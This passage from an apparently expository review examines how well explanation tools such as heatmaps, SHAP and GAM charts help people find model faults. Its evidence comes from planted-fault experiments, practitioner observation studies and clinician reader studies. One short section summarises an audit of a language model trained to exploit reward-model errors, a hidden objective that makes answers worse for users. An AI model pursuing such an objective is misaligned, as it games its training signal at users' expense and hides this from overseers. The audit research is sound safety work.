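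The two experiments also used different sets of methods. The 2022 study did not include Grad-CAM, which did well in the textbook. The plain gradient, which both experiments used, missed the corner in 44% of unmarked images. A high-contrast square in a fixed position is also about the easiest shortcut to locate, while a blur has no such spot for a heatmap to mark.

The main difference is what the observer knows. Someone who has heard about the marker can open ten unmarked images, find the corner bright in about nine of them and conclude that the network is faulty. Someone who hasn't would see a bright patch over empty background, and might investigate it or dismiss it as a quirk of the attribution method, which it sometimes is. Nobody has tested which they would do, because the textbook experiment involved no users.

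Adebayo and colleagues recommend that users who suspect a model relies on a particular feature choose an image that contains it and compute the heatmap for the class it might predict. In the horse case, the researchers happened to meet both conditions with the picture they opened. Heatmaps are therefore much better for checking a suspected fault than for finding one nobody has thought of.

### Planted objectives in language models

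*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a similar test on a language model, in which the planted fault was an objective instead of a feature of the input. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly, even when this made its answers worse for the user.

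Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the model into revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

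Access clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inspection tools, because the successful teams could also read the data from which the model had learned its objective. The teams also knew there was something to find, unlike an engineer checking an ordinary model.

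## Observing practitioners as they work with the tools

Practitioners at work choose what to open, run their own checks and decide when they have seen enough, whereas participants in the planted-fault studies judged heatmaps that the researchers had chosen. To study how practitioners work, researchers give them a faulty model and an explanation tool and watch them use it. The participants in these observational studies are mostly data scientists and engineers, not doctors, and most of the models use tabular data.

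### Income data with a spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced, and built six such problems into a task. They then recruited 11 people with machine-learning experience at a large technology company and gave each a notebook with data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a short tutorial and an explanation tool.

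Five participants used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which needs no separate attribution method because it simply adds up one function per feature:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each function can have any shape, but it depends on only one feature, so the software can draw it as a curve. The curve for age shows exactly how much the model adds to a person's score at each age. These curves are the model, so they necessarily represent it accurately. The two models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904).

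| Problem | What the researchers built in | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicates | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate categories | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
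| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours sorted into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Participants found 2.5 problems each on average, according to Kaur and colleagues (the counts in the table give 2.6). Even this overstates what they learned from the charts, because 18 of the 29 finds concerned the age of the data or the 20 mistakes, which a data scientist can recognise without reading a chart. Participants found the other four problems, all faults in the data, only 11 times out of a possible 44. The scoring was also generous, since each question about these faults named the feature concerned and participants got credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

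The fault in the age column imitates a common way of filling in missing values. Suppose 10,000 of the 40,000 people in a dataset are high earners, including 300 of the 1,000 people aged 38. Entering 38 as the age of a tenth of all high earners adds about 1,000 people to that age group. The share of high earners among 38-year-olds rises from 30% to about 65%, and a model trained on the data learns a strong association between being 38 and having a high income.

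Both tools displayed the resulting spike. The explanations were correct, because the model did treat 38-year-olds differently. Participants could have noticed the problem by asking why people of 38 should earn so much more than people of 37 or 39. Instead, one GAM user wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran several checks on the data, including a comparison of averages that agreed with SHAP, then concluded, "All's good!" and reported the highest possible confidence. But the comparison used the same altered data as the model, so it was bound to agree. Counting the people of each age would have revealed far too many 38-year-olds.

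Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Some trusted the tools because they were popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Two participants, by contrast, made little use of their tool. One of them, a SHAP user, realised partway through that they had misunderstood the scores and wanted to recheck every earlier answer. This participant also noticed that the charts had different axis ranges. Many of the others overlooked this and misjudged how much each feature had contributed.

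### Charts with the wrong names

To find out how common such behaviour was, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Participants could not run code, but they saw the results of common commands. The researchers randomly assigned each person to SHAP or the GAM, and to genuine or altered charts. To make the altered charts, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. Marital status, for instance, moved from the top of the SHAP ranking to the bottom.

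People who saw altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did react to the content of the charts. But they rated the explanations just as reasonable, and the model just as ready for deployment, as the other group did. Few people in either group voiced suspicion of the data, the model or the tool. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model's readiness above the middle of the scale.

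Some participants invented explanations to fit the altered charts. One wrote that being white, married, college-educated and employed full-time in the private sector indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Others paid little attention to the charts. One participant who saw genuine charts would have deployed the model because its performance figures looked good. The researchers had not altered those figures, which may partly explain why the readiness ratings did not fall.

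Both groups in the survey had reason to be cautious about deploying the model, even the group that saw the genuine charts, because the model was trained on the data with the planted faults. The survey therefore doesn't show how people would have rated a sound model.

Most participants also misunderstood what the charts showed. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis in explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% could do so for the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axis at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels.

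GAM users answered more questions about the charts correctly than SHAP users did, felt more confident that they understood the charts and found the task less demanding. They also lost more confidence in the model when the names were wrong. Kaur and colleagues count these results in favour of GAMs, but the advantage could come from the curves, the simpler model or the layout of the charts, because all of these differed between the tools. On the most important decision, whether to deploy the model, GAM users were just as willing as SHAP users.

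People with more machine-learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower readiness ratings. This finding was exploratory, and careful people may be better at both reading charts and doubting models. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) provides stronger evidence for a causal link. It tested people without machine-learning expertise on explanations of biased models. Charts redesigned to be easier to understand made participants notice more bias and trust the models less.

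### Debugging a bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. They asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to take over a model from a fictional departed intern. The model sorted photographs into ten species of bird. The practitioners had an hour to decide whether it was ready to deploy and, if not, what to improve. Six had little or no experience with image models, and seven had at least four years.

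The researchers had planted faults by choosing which photographs the model learned from:

- Every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photograph did. Some test photographs of the woodpecker had no cactus, so the model made visible mistakes.
- The model recognised hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them. The test photographs also had water, so the model gave the right answers.
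- The pine grosbeaks in training were mostly red males. The model therefore mistook the yellow females for American goldfinches.

The tool had five tabs. One listed the features experts would use to recognise each species. Another showed a confusion matrix, a table with the true species along one side and the model's answers along the other. Clicking on a cell, such as the one for grosbeaks that the model had called goldfinches, opened four columns of photographs and heatmaps. Two columns showed cases where the model had confused the two species, in either direction, and the other two showed correct answers for each species. A dashboard combined these views, and a search tab let users find images and explanations by feature.

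The remaining tab gave a global explanation in words. To produce it, the researchers made heatmaps with SmoothGrad and had crowd workers name what they saw in the highlighted areas. The software then counted how often each feature appeared with each answer. If "cactus" appeared in the highlighted areas of 20 out of 100 images, it scored 20% for frequency. If the model was right about 5 of those 20 images, "cactus" scored 25% for accuracy. A third score measured how strongly the feature distinguished one species from the others.

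These tables are easy to read, but they inherit the weaknesses of the heatmaps. A crowd worker writes "cactus" when the highlighted area contains a cactus, even if the model responded only to its colour. Four participants questioned whether the words described what the model used. Only two asked how the software computed the heatmaps, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might contain noise.

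Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. Participants scored one point for a bug with a sensible fix and half a point for a well-described bug without one. The average score was 3.5 points, and the highest was 7. Balayn and colleagues left three people with long experience of image models out of their charts of the results. These three found fewer than two bugs each, mostly because they did not want to examine the model's features. If the 3.5 average also excludes them, the average for all 18 participants is at most about 3.2.

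Participants first explored on their own, and the researchers later discussed four particular failures with each one. Most people did not consider that correct answers could hide a fault until the researchers nudged them. Hearing how other participants had used the tool was also enough to help people who were stuck. The scores therefore reflect both the tool and the help of a well-informed interviewer.

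### Moving between single images and summaries

Some participants noticed something odd in one heatmap, then opened more images or checked whether the same feature appeared in the global table. Others began with a surprising word in the table, such as "water" or "branch", and confirmed it in a few heatmaps. Many combined the two approaches. Balayn and colleagues had also interviewed practitioners before building the tool. Those practitioners had fewer kinds of explanation, and most did not check their guesses at all.

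Frequent failures were easier to understand from the global table, and rare ones from individual images. The table quickly showed that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks, but not why the model had called one American goldfinch a pine grosbeak. The reason was visible in the photograph, whose brightness made the bird look reddish.

The table could also mislead participants. Some focused on an interesting feature that occurred in very few images. Some participants using heatmaps formed a wrong idea from a handful of images and proposed a fix without checking further.

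Habit affected which tools people used. Most participants with long experience of image models kept to heatmaps and were wary of the unfamiliar tables, while those with less experience moved more freely between the two. Only half of the participants used the search tab, although it was well suited to testing a guess. A few of them searched twice, adding one feature the second time to see how much it mattered.

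### What the participants missed

The merganser fault was hard to find because nothing in the confusion matrix indicated it. Participants mostly opened cells with many errors, and often forgot that the model could identify a species accurately while relying on a bad feature. Some participants investigating an error found such a fault by accident when they glanced at the adjacent columns of correct answers and saw that the heatmaps marked the background there too.

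Others looked at the heatmaps of correct answers and wrongly assumed that any feature the model had used to get the right answer must be a good reason for it. They dismissed the features behind its wrong answers as irrelevant. In the merganser's case, someone reasoning this way would take the model's use of the water as evidence that the model was sound. Participants reconsidered when the researchers warned them about this assumption.

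Balayn and colleagues attribute one participant's result to confirmation bias. After looking at a few images, the participant decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species. They took images of other species as confirmation and stopped, without working out which colours and species were affected or looking for any other bug.

The idea was partly right, since the model used red for grosbeaks and green for monk parakeets. But looking at more brightly coloured birds was a weak test, because a heatmap cannot separate a bird's colour from its shape. Female grosbeaks would have been better, because they have the males' shape but not their red colour. This example describes one person's behaviour as the researchers interpreted it. To measure how common the bias is, an experiment has to vary what people believe beforehand.

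Participants also used the expert notes unevenly. Two worked out that the model was missing the difference in body colour between two kinds of woodpecker. But they did not open the notes on grosbeaks and goldfinches, where they would have learned that male and female grosbeaks differ in colour.

### Why the two studies differ

Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists trust explanation tools too readily and misuse them, while Balayn and colleagues concluded that most practitioners can debug a model with one. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how the researchers set up and scored the tasks.

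| | Income data | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 18 |
| Display | Charts of table columns | Photographs, heatmaps, feature tables and expert notes |
| Task | Answer ten questions about the data and model | Decide whether to deploy the model and how to improve it |
| Help from researchers | Questions that named a feature but not the fault | Free exploration, then discussion of four failures |
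| Credit | Any sign of suspicion | Half a point for a bug, one point with a fix |
| Average | 2.5 out of 6 problems | 3.5 points |

Anyone can see in the photograph that a cactus is not part of a woodpecker. A spike at age 38 is harder to dismiss, because income does change with age and 38 falls within most people's best earning years. The bird tool also showed correct and incorrect answers side by side and described what an expert would look for, while the income notebook did not show what a normal age curve should look like.

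The instructions probably mattered too. In the bird task, the researchers asked people to look for problems and then raised specific failures. The income questions were about what the charts showed for a feature, which encouraged people to describe the spike instead of doubting it. But a general warning may not be enough, since in the dog-breed study it made no difference to heatmap users' median rating of the faulty network.

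The scoring was more lenient for the income data, which should have narrowed the apparent gap. But the averages are not comparable, because the tasks contained different faults and participants in the bird study earned points for fixing faults as well as finding them. A participant in that study could get 3.5 points by finding seven faults without fixing any, or by fully solving three and describing a fourth.

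Both studies are also very small. If 4 out of 11 people notice the spike, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among similar people runs from 11% to 69%. For two-thirds of 18 people, it runs from 41% to 87%. The two intervals overlap widely, and the studies also used different tasks.

Neither observation included a group that worked without explanations, so neither can show whether the tools helped. The participants who worked with bird photographs might have found the grosbeak fault from the photographs and the confusion matrix alone. All the participants worked on an unfamiliar model for about an hour, with nobody's safety or money at stake. None of those who worked with bird photographs were bird experts, whereas a radiologist knows far more about X-rays than about the model.

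Close observation can reveal how a mistake happens. The researchers learned that someone answering the age question had noticed the spike, checked it against the same faulty data and felt reassured, which they could not have learned from a low score. The merganser results likewise show where people failed to look, so a designer can make a specific change, such as opening a sample of correct answers by default.

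### Four rankings instead of one

Okeson and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington tested a change to the global ranking of features. They interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools, and all ten relied on rankings by average attribution, even though they knew averages could mislead.

The researchers added three other rankings. The first uses the range, which is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attributions. The second uses the typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5% of attributions so that a few extreme cases don't dominate. The third counts how often a feature is among the three most important for a single prediction.

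On the same census data, without the faults Kaur and colleagues planted, the order of features depended heavily on how they were ranked. Capital loss came eighth by average attribution but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain had a higher average attribution than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

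Seven of the ten developers then examined a model, first with the usual ranking alone and then with all four rankings. Most at first described the model in terms of three to five features. The extra rankings made them less certain, and one no longer knew which ranking to trust. Five of the seven said they would investigate features that ranked high on one list and low on another. One did this for capital gain and traced the disagreement to outliers.

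Another developer examined a model that predicted the risk of death from health survey data. The new rankings led this person to look more closely at blood pressure, where the data had a fault that nobody had planted. One group of patients had diastolic values below 20. Diastolic pressure in a living patient is normally several times higher, so the values were probably missing or mistyped.

Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the extra doubt may have come from taking a second look. The first notebook already contained detailed plots of every attribution, so the information was available but did not stand out. Several developers also worried that comparing four rankings would take too long. One said that people in industry are often short of time and might skip the comparison.

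### A controlled comparison

Harmanpreet Kaur and a different team later ran an experiment with the comparison group that the earlier study lacked. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and gave them the census data with two of the earlier faults, the false ages and the duplicated education column. Two groups saw fixed charts from a GAM or SHAP. Two others used interactive programs, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool, which let users change a person's details and see how the prediction changed. The control group had an ordinary notebook with no ready-made explanations.

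Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income.

| Group | Correct answers | Minutes | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

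The control group did significantly better than each of the other groups but took four to six times as long. Interactive controls did not help. People found the interactive programs more tiring than the fixed charts and no more informative, and one complained of "too many clicks" for a small change. The GAM's earlier advantage over SHAP almost disappeared.

Kaur and colleagues explain the result with bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people make decisions with limited time, information and mental capacity. They often settle for an answer that seems good enough, which Simon called satisficing. A chart can encourage this by showing an answer that looks right straight away. The control group had to read documentation and write code, which kept them engaged. Experience with machine learning did not make people less likely to satisfice, but it slightly reduced the number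 of wrong answers they took from a quick look at a chart. People who answered more accurately tended to be less confident.

The scores could also reflect guessing. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so guessing would score 40%. All four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. The What-If Tool group gave 21 accurate answers, 75 plausible ones and 19 clearly wrong ones. Three of the five options counted as plausible, so choosing at random would have produced about 23, 69 and 23. Some participants may have been satisficing, but others may hardly have tried. The GAM group gave only half as many clearly wrong answers as guessing would produce, so not all of its members were guessing.

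Recruitment could have contributed to this. The researchers advertised on social media and messaging platforms and paid everyone $25, however well they did. They removed seven responses that looked like spam. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) recruited on public forums for a similar study, *From Curiosity to Caution*. In interviews, they found that most participants knew much less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the task, so they discarded that round and started again.

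The control group also had access to some explanations. It received links to explanation software, and the hint for at least one question contained the chart that the other groups saw automatically. The experiment therefore shows that people who had to seek out explanations did better than those who received them at once, but it doesn't show that people would do better with no explanations.

### Experience and the order of looking

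In their second round, Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on passenger data from the Titanic. The novices built their understanding around the charts and often treated them as the truth. The experts began with the data, formed their own hypotheses and used SHAP only to check them. But their caution also led several to blame SHAP when a problem in the data or the model made a chart look odd, and they took this as a reason to ignore the tool. Only two recognized that SHAP had revealed a fault that lay elsewhere.

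The novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the model correctly and the experts 74.2%. With so few people and such varied scores, this difference could easily be due to chance. The experts were also young (all participants were between 21 and 30), and the researchers had separated them from the novices mainly by a test of AI knowledge.

The experts' habit of starting with the data may still be worth copying. *DECODE* (2026) describes a tool for checking automatically written descriptions of a model's internal features. It groups descriptions that agree, and users can compare them with the examples that activate the feature. One expert looked at the groups first and then overrode three labels under their influence. Two others always formed their own view from the examples first, and neither showed this effect. Three people who chose their own way of working are not enough to establish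 that the order caused the difference, but the paper recommends that such tools make users look at the evidence before the summary.

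## Experiments with clinicians: decisions with and without heatmaps

Observing people at work can reveal how they make mistakes, but researchers need to compare decisions made with and without heatmaps to tell whether a heatmap caused or prevented a mistake. Most experiments with clinicians are reader studies, in which participants judge a fixed set of cases under different conditions. Each case has a reference answer, such as a biopsy result, so researchers can count how often participants reach the right diagnosis under each condition.

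### Separating the heatmap from the AI's answer

A heatmap usually comes with an AI's diagnosis, and the diagnosis alone can make doctors more accurate. Comparing doctors who have both with doctors who have neither therefore doesn't isolate the heatmap's effect. To measure that effect, a study needs to compare doctors who see the diagnosis and the heatmap with doctors who see only the same AI's diagnosis.

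In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours from MRI scans. Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the answer and a heatmap. The 0.8 points added by the heatmap could easily be due to chance. The neurosurgeons changed their minds only when the AI disagreed with them, so their decisions became more like the AI's. The heatmaps gave no clinical reasons that might have helped them recognise a wrong answer.

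Average accuracy can also hide a harmful effect, because it depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a heatmap raises doctors' accuracy from 90% to 94% on cases the AI gets right, but lowers it from 50% to 40% on cases the AI gets wrong. Their average accuracy would still rise if the AI were right on more than about 71% of cases.

| Accuracy of the AI | Doctors with AI only | Doctors with AI and heatmap |
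|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| 60% | 74.0% | 72.4% |

Although the heatmap has the same effect on the doctors in both rows, a study of the more accurate AI would show a benefit and a study of the less accurate one would show harm. Researchers therefore need to count the cases with wrong advice separately and include enough of them to measure the effect.

### Two melanoma studies with different results

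In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built an AI that distinguishes melanomas from moles. It looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The dermatologists who advised the team did not want rainbow-coloured heatmaps, because the colours hid the lesion and forced them to switch between two images. The AI instead names each feature in words and draws a white outline around the area with the highest Grad-CAM attributions.

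Unlike an ordinary heatmap, these explanations show what the AI found as well as where. The researchers had also trained the network to make its Grad-CAM heatmaps match areas that dermatologists had marked, so the explanations were plausible by design. The results therefore apply to an unusually clear kind of explanation and may not carry over to plain heatmaps.

The 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists, diagnosed the same 15 images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked unaided in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a participant identified correctly, rose from 66.2% unaided to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. It was 73.2% with the explanation added, but this further increase was not statistically significant.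 With explanations, 52 participants did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

With explanations, the participants' confidence in their own diagnoses nevertheless rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. The AI's balanced accuracy on the test images was 81%, so most participants would probably have scored higher by copying its answers.

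A later experiment did find a benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved version of the AI with 76 dermatologists. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images while seeing the AI's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same images at least two weeks later while seeing both the AI's diagnosis and an explanation.

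| Study | Unaided | AI's answer | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma 2024, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma 2025, 76 dermatologists | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Chanda and colleagues offer three reasons for the different results. The 2025 program showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier one also showed doubtful explanations, which may have confused people. The newer AI was also more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its test images. Finally, the dermatologists in 2025 only had to make a diagnosis, while participants in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image.

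The two headline findings may differ less than they appear to. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, and judging by the reported p-values, a gap that size between two such studies could easily arise by chance. Both gains are also small. With 16 images, half of them melanomas, one more correct answer raises a dermatologist's balanced accuracy by 6.25 points, so an average gain of 2.8 points is slightly less than one extra correct image for every two dermatologists.

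In both studies, participants also saw the explanations last, after they had already seen the same images in the same order. Some of the improvement in the 2025 study could therefore come from practice or from thinking about a lesion again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because research on radiologists suggests that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a dermatologist can get better at a task without remembering the images. A group that saw the AI's diagnosis twice without an explanation would have shown how much people improve through repetition alone.

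Even if the explanations caused the gain, they did not necessarily help the dermatologists catch the AI's mistakes. In the 753 cases in the eye-tracking analysis, dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The AI was more accurate than the average dermatologist, so agreeing with it more often would raise the dermatologists' accuracy even if they had become no better at telling good advice from bad.

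The eye-tracking data suggest that dermatologists looked at the explanations. When they agreed with the AI, their gaze settled on an average of 14.2 points without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Dermatologists evidently spent more effort on cases where they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation. Eye movements cannot show whether they were testing the AI's reasons or searching for features of their own.

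It is also unclear which clinicians benefit most from explanations. In the 2024 study, those with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying lens) gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added. The 2025 study found no such pattern, but it measured experience in years of practice, and dermatologists can practise for years without using dermoscopy much.

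### Sleep scoring with attributions on the signals

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested explanations with eight professional sleep scorers, who marked arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. Each recording contains hours of signals from dozens of channels, too much to fit on one screen. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

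The AI estimates the probability that an arousal begins at each moment and suggests one wherever this probability exceeds 0.11. The researchers chose such a low threshold because they considered a missed arousal worse than a false alarm, which a scorer can ignore.

The program runs in a web browser. A graph at the top shows the patient's sleep stages over the whole night, and a timeline marks every arousal the AI suggests. The main window shows the raw signals for a short stretch of the recording, with shading where the AI predicts an arousal will begin. The scorer can accept a suggestion, adjust its position or add an arousal by hand.

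With explanations switched on, the program also shows:

- a curve of the AI's confidence over time, with the threshold drawn in;
- a dashed line at the most likely start of the arousal;
- a graphic of the ten channels that mattered most for that suggestion, with dots on the parts of each signal that contributed to it;
- a bar chart that ranks the channels by their importance across many arousals.

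The dots are a heatmap for signals, and darker green means a higher attribution. Each graphic covers 60 seconds around the suggested start. Scorers can choose among three levels of detail, which set how high an attribution must be to appear. The program hides negative attributions, so scorers cannot see which parts of the recording counted against an arousal.

The attributions come from DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activity of the network's neurons with their activity for a reference input, in this case random noise. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may produce artefacts in some channels because the signals differ so much. They saw this as a chance to test whether the scorers would notice an unfaithful explanation.

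The bar chart gave the scorers a reason for doubt. It ranked abdominal movement, pulse and chest movement as the most important signals, but clinical guidelines require every arousal to be visible in the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. The model may have learned to rely on bodily changes that often accompany an arousal, or the noise reference may have distorted the ranking. One scorer said the AI used very different data from what scorers normally look at, and another wanted it to give more weight to the EEG. The group still rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility.

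### What the 30% gain measures

Each scorer worked under four conditions. In two, the scorer saw the AI's suggestions from the start. In the other two, the scorer marked the recording by hand and then used the AI to check the result. In each pair, the AI came with explanations in only one condition. The researchers varied the order of the conditions, but each condition always used the same patient's recording, from the start of the measurement until 1 a.m.

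They scored performance with F1, which counts correctly marked arousals (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed arousals (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

They then divided each scorer's F1 by the score the AI achieved alone on the same recording. The table gives the averages, with the median length of each session.

| Condition | Scorer with AI | AI alone | Ratio | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
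| From the start, no explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 |
| From the start, explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Later check, no explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 |
| Later check, explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 |

The published gain of about 30% is the increase from 0.69 to 0.90 between the last two ratios. The scorers' own F1 rose by only about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. The rest of the gain comes from dividing by the AI's score, which happened to be lower on the recording with explanations. A scorer with the same F1 on both recordings would appear to have improved by 14%.

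Kraft and colleagues divided the scorers' F1 by the AI's to allow for recordings of different difficulty, but the ratio mainly shows how closely a person follows the AI. They warn that a high ratio does not guarantee greater accuracy. When the scorers had AI from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58), although the ratio was higher. A statistical test on the eight scorers cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recording, because all eight had explanations for one patient and none for the other.

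The gain also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. As their main reference, the researchers used the hospital's original labels, the same kind the AI had learned from. A single expert had marked each recording. As a second reference, they built a consensus for two of the recordings from the hospital's labels and the eight scorers' manual marks.

To build the consensus, they grouped marks that lay close together in time and then estimated two things in turn: how likely each group was to be a real arousal, and how reliable each scorer was. If $\pi$ is the current estimate that a group is real, $L$ the probability of the scorers' marks if it is real, and $M$ their probability if it is not, the new estimate is

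$$P = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1 - \pi) M}$$

Suppose three scorers each mark 80% of real arousals and wrongly mark 30% of the other groups, and two of the three mark a moment. Then $L = 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ and $M = 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.063$. Starting from $\pi = 0.5$, the estimate rises to 0.67, so the moment enters the consensus. The software repeats both estimates until they stop changing.

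| Reference | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital labels | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The AI considerably improved the scorers' agreement with the hospital labels, but on average it made no difference to their agreement with the consensus. With its help, the scorers found more of the consensus arousals but also accepted more false alarms. Most of them added many marks during the later check and deleted few or none. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers generally could not tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

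The consensus isn't a neutral standard either, since it consists mostly of the participants' own unaided marks. The scorers also agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, so there may be no reliable right answer. But the comparison shows that the AI moved people towards the standard of the hospital that trained it, which a sleep laboratory might welcome if it wants its staff to follow that standard. The researchers used only the hospital labels to compare scoring with and without the AI's explanations, so the 30% gain does not show that explanations made the scorers more accurate by their profession's standards.

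With the AI's help, one scorer's F1 against the hospital labels rose from 0.44 to 0.56, while F1 against the consensus stayed at 0.39 and false alarms rose from 156 to 236. In the condition with AI from the start and no explanations, the same scorer looked only at the moments the AI had suggested, and so would have missed any arousal the AI missed, and finished in five minutes. The scorer's arousal count was still the closest to the hospital's in that condition, because the AI did well on that recording.

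Doctors base their diagnosis on the number of arousals, so Kraft and colleagues also compared the scorers' totals with the hospital's. When scorers used the AI as a later check, they undercounted by an average of 24 percentage points less than when they had it from the start. Explanations made no significant difference to the counts. When scorers used the AI as a later check with explanations, their average error fell from 35 arousals without AI to 21, but this improvement was not significant either.

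Explanations also lengthened the median session from 18 to 36 minutes when the AI was available from the start, and from 38 to 66 minutes when it served as a later check. The study required participants to engage with the explanations, so experienced users might be faster. One scorer said the work went much faster with explanations, which was true when the AI was available from the start, but in the later check that person took about twice as long with them. The scorers rated their trust in the AI with explanations at 8.8 out of 10, slightly higher than the 8.4 they gave for confidence in their own manual scoring.

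### Following wrong advice

In the sleep study, the AI's mistakes were genuine, so the researchers could not control how many there were or where they occurred. Other researchers write the wrong answers themselves. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) used this method without heatmaps, so its results give a baseline for how far wrong advice alone can mislead. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from a normal result to one that strongly suggests cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a category that they were told came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, so that the radiologists would come to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

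| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong advice wrong.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested whether explanations reduce this effect. Ninety-two radiologists rated both breasts in 15 mammograms, making 2,760 decisions. The researchers again made the suggestions themselves but told participants that they came from a real AI. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Half of the errors made the breast look healthier than it was, and half more suspicious.

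One part of the experiment compared three groups that could all see the AI's suggestions. One group could also open a heatmap, and another could open both the heatmap and a bar chart of case attributes, such as the shape of a mass and the patient's age. In the other part, everyone had both the heatmap and the bar chart, but some participants first watched a video about the strengths of AI, its weaknesses or both.

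Overall, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. For most of the breasts with a wrong suggestion, the radiologists' average error was in the same direction as the AI's.

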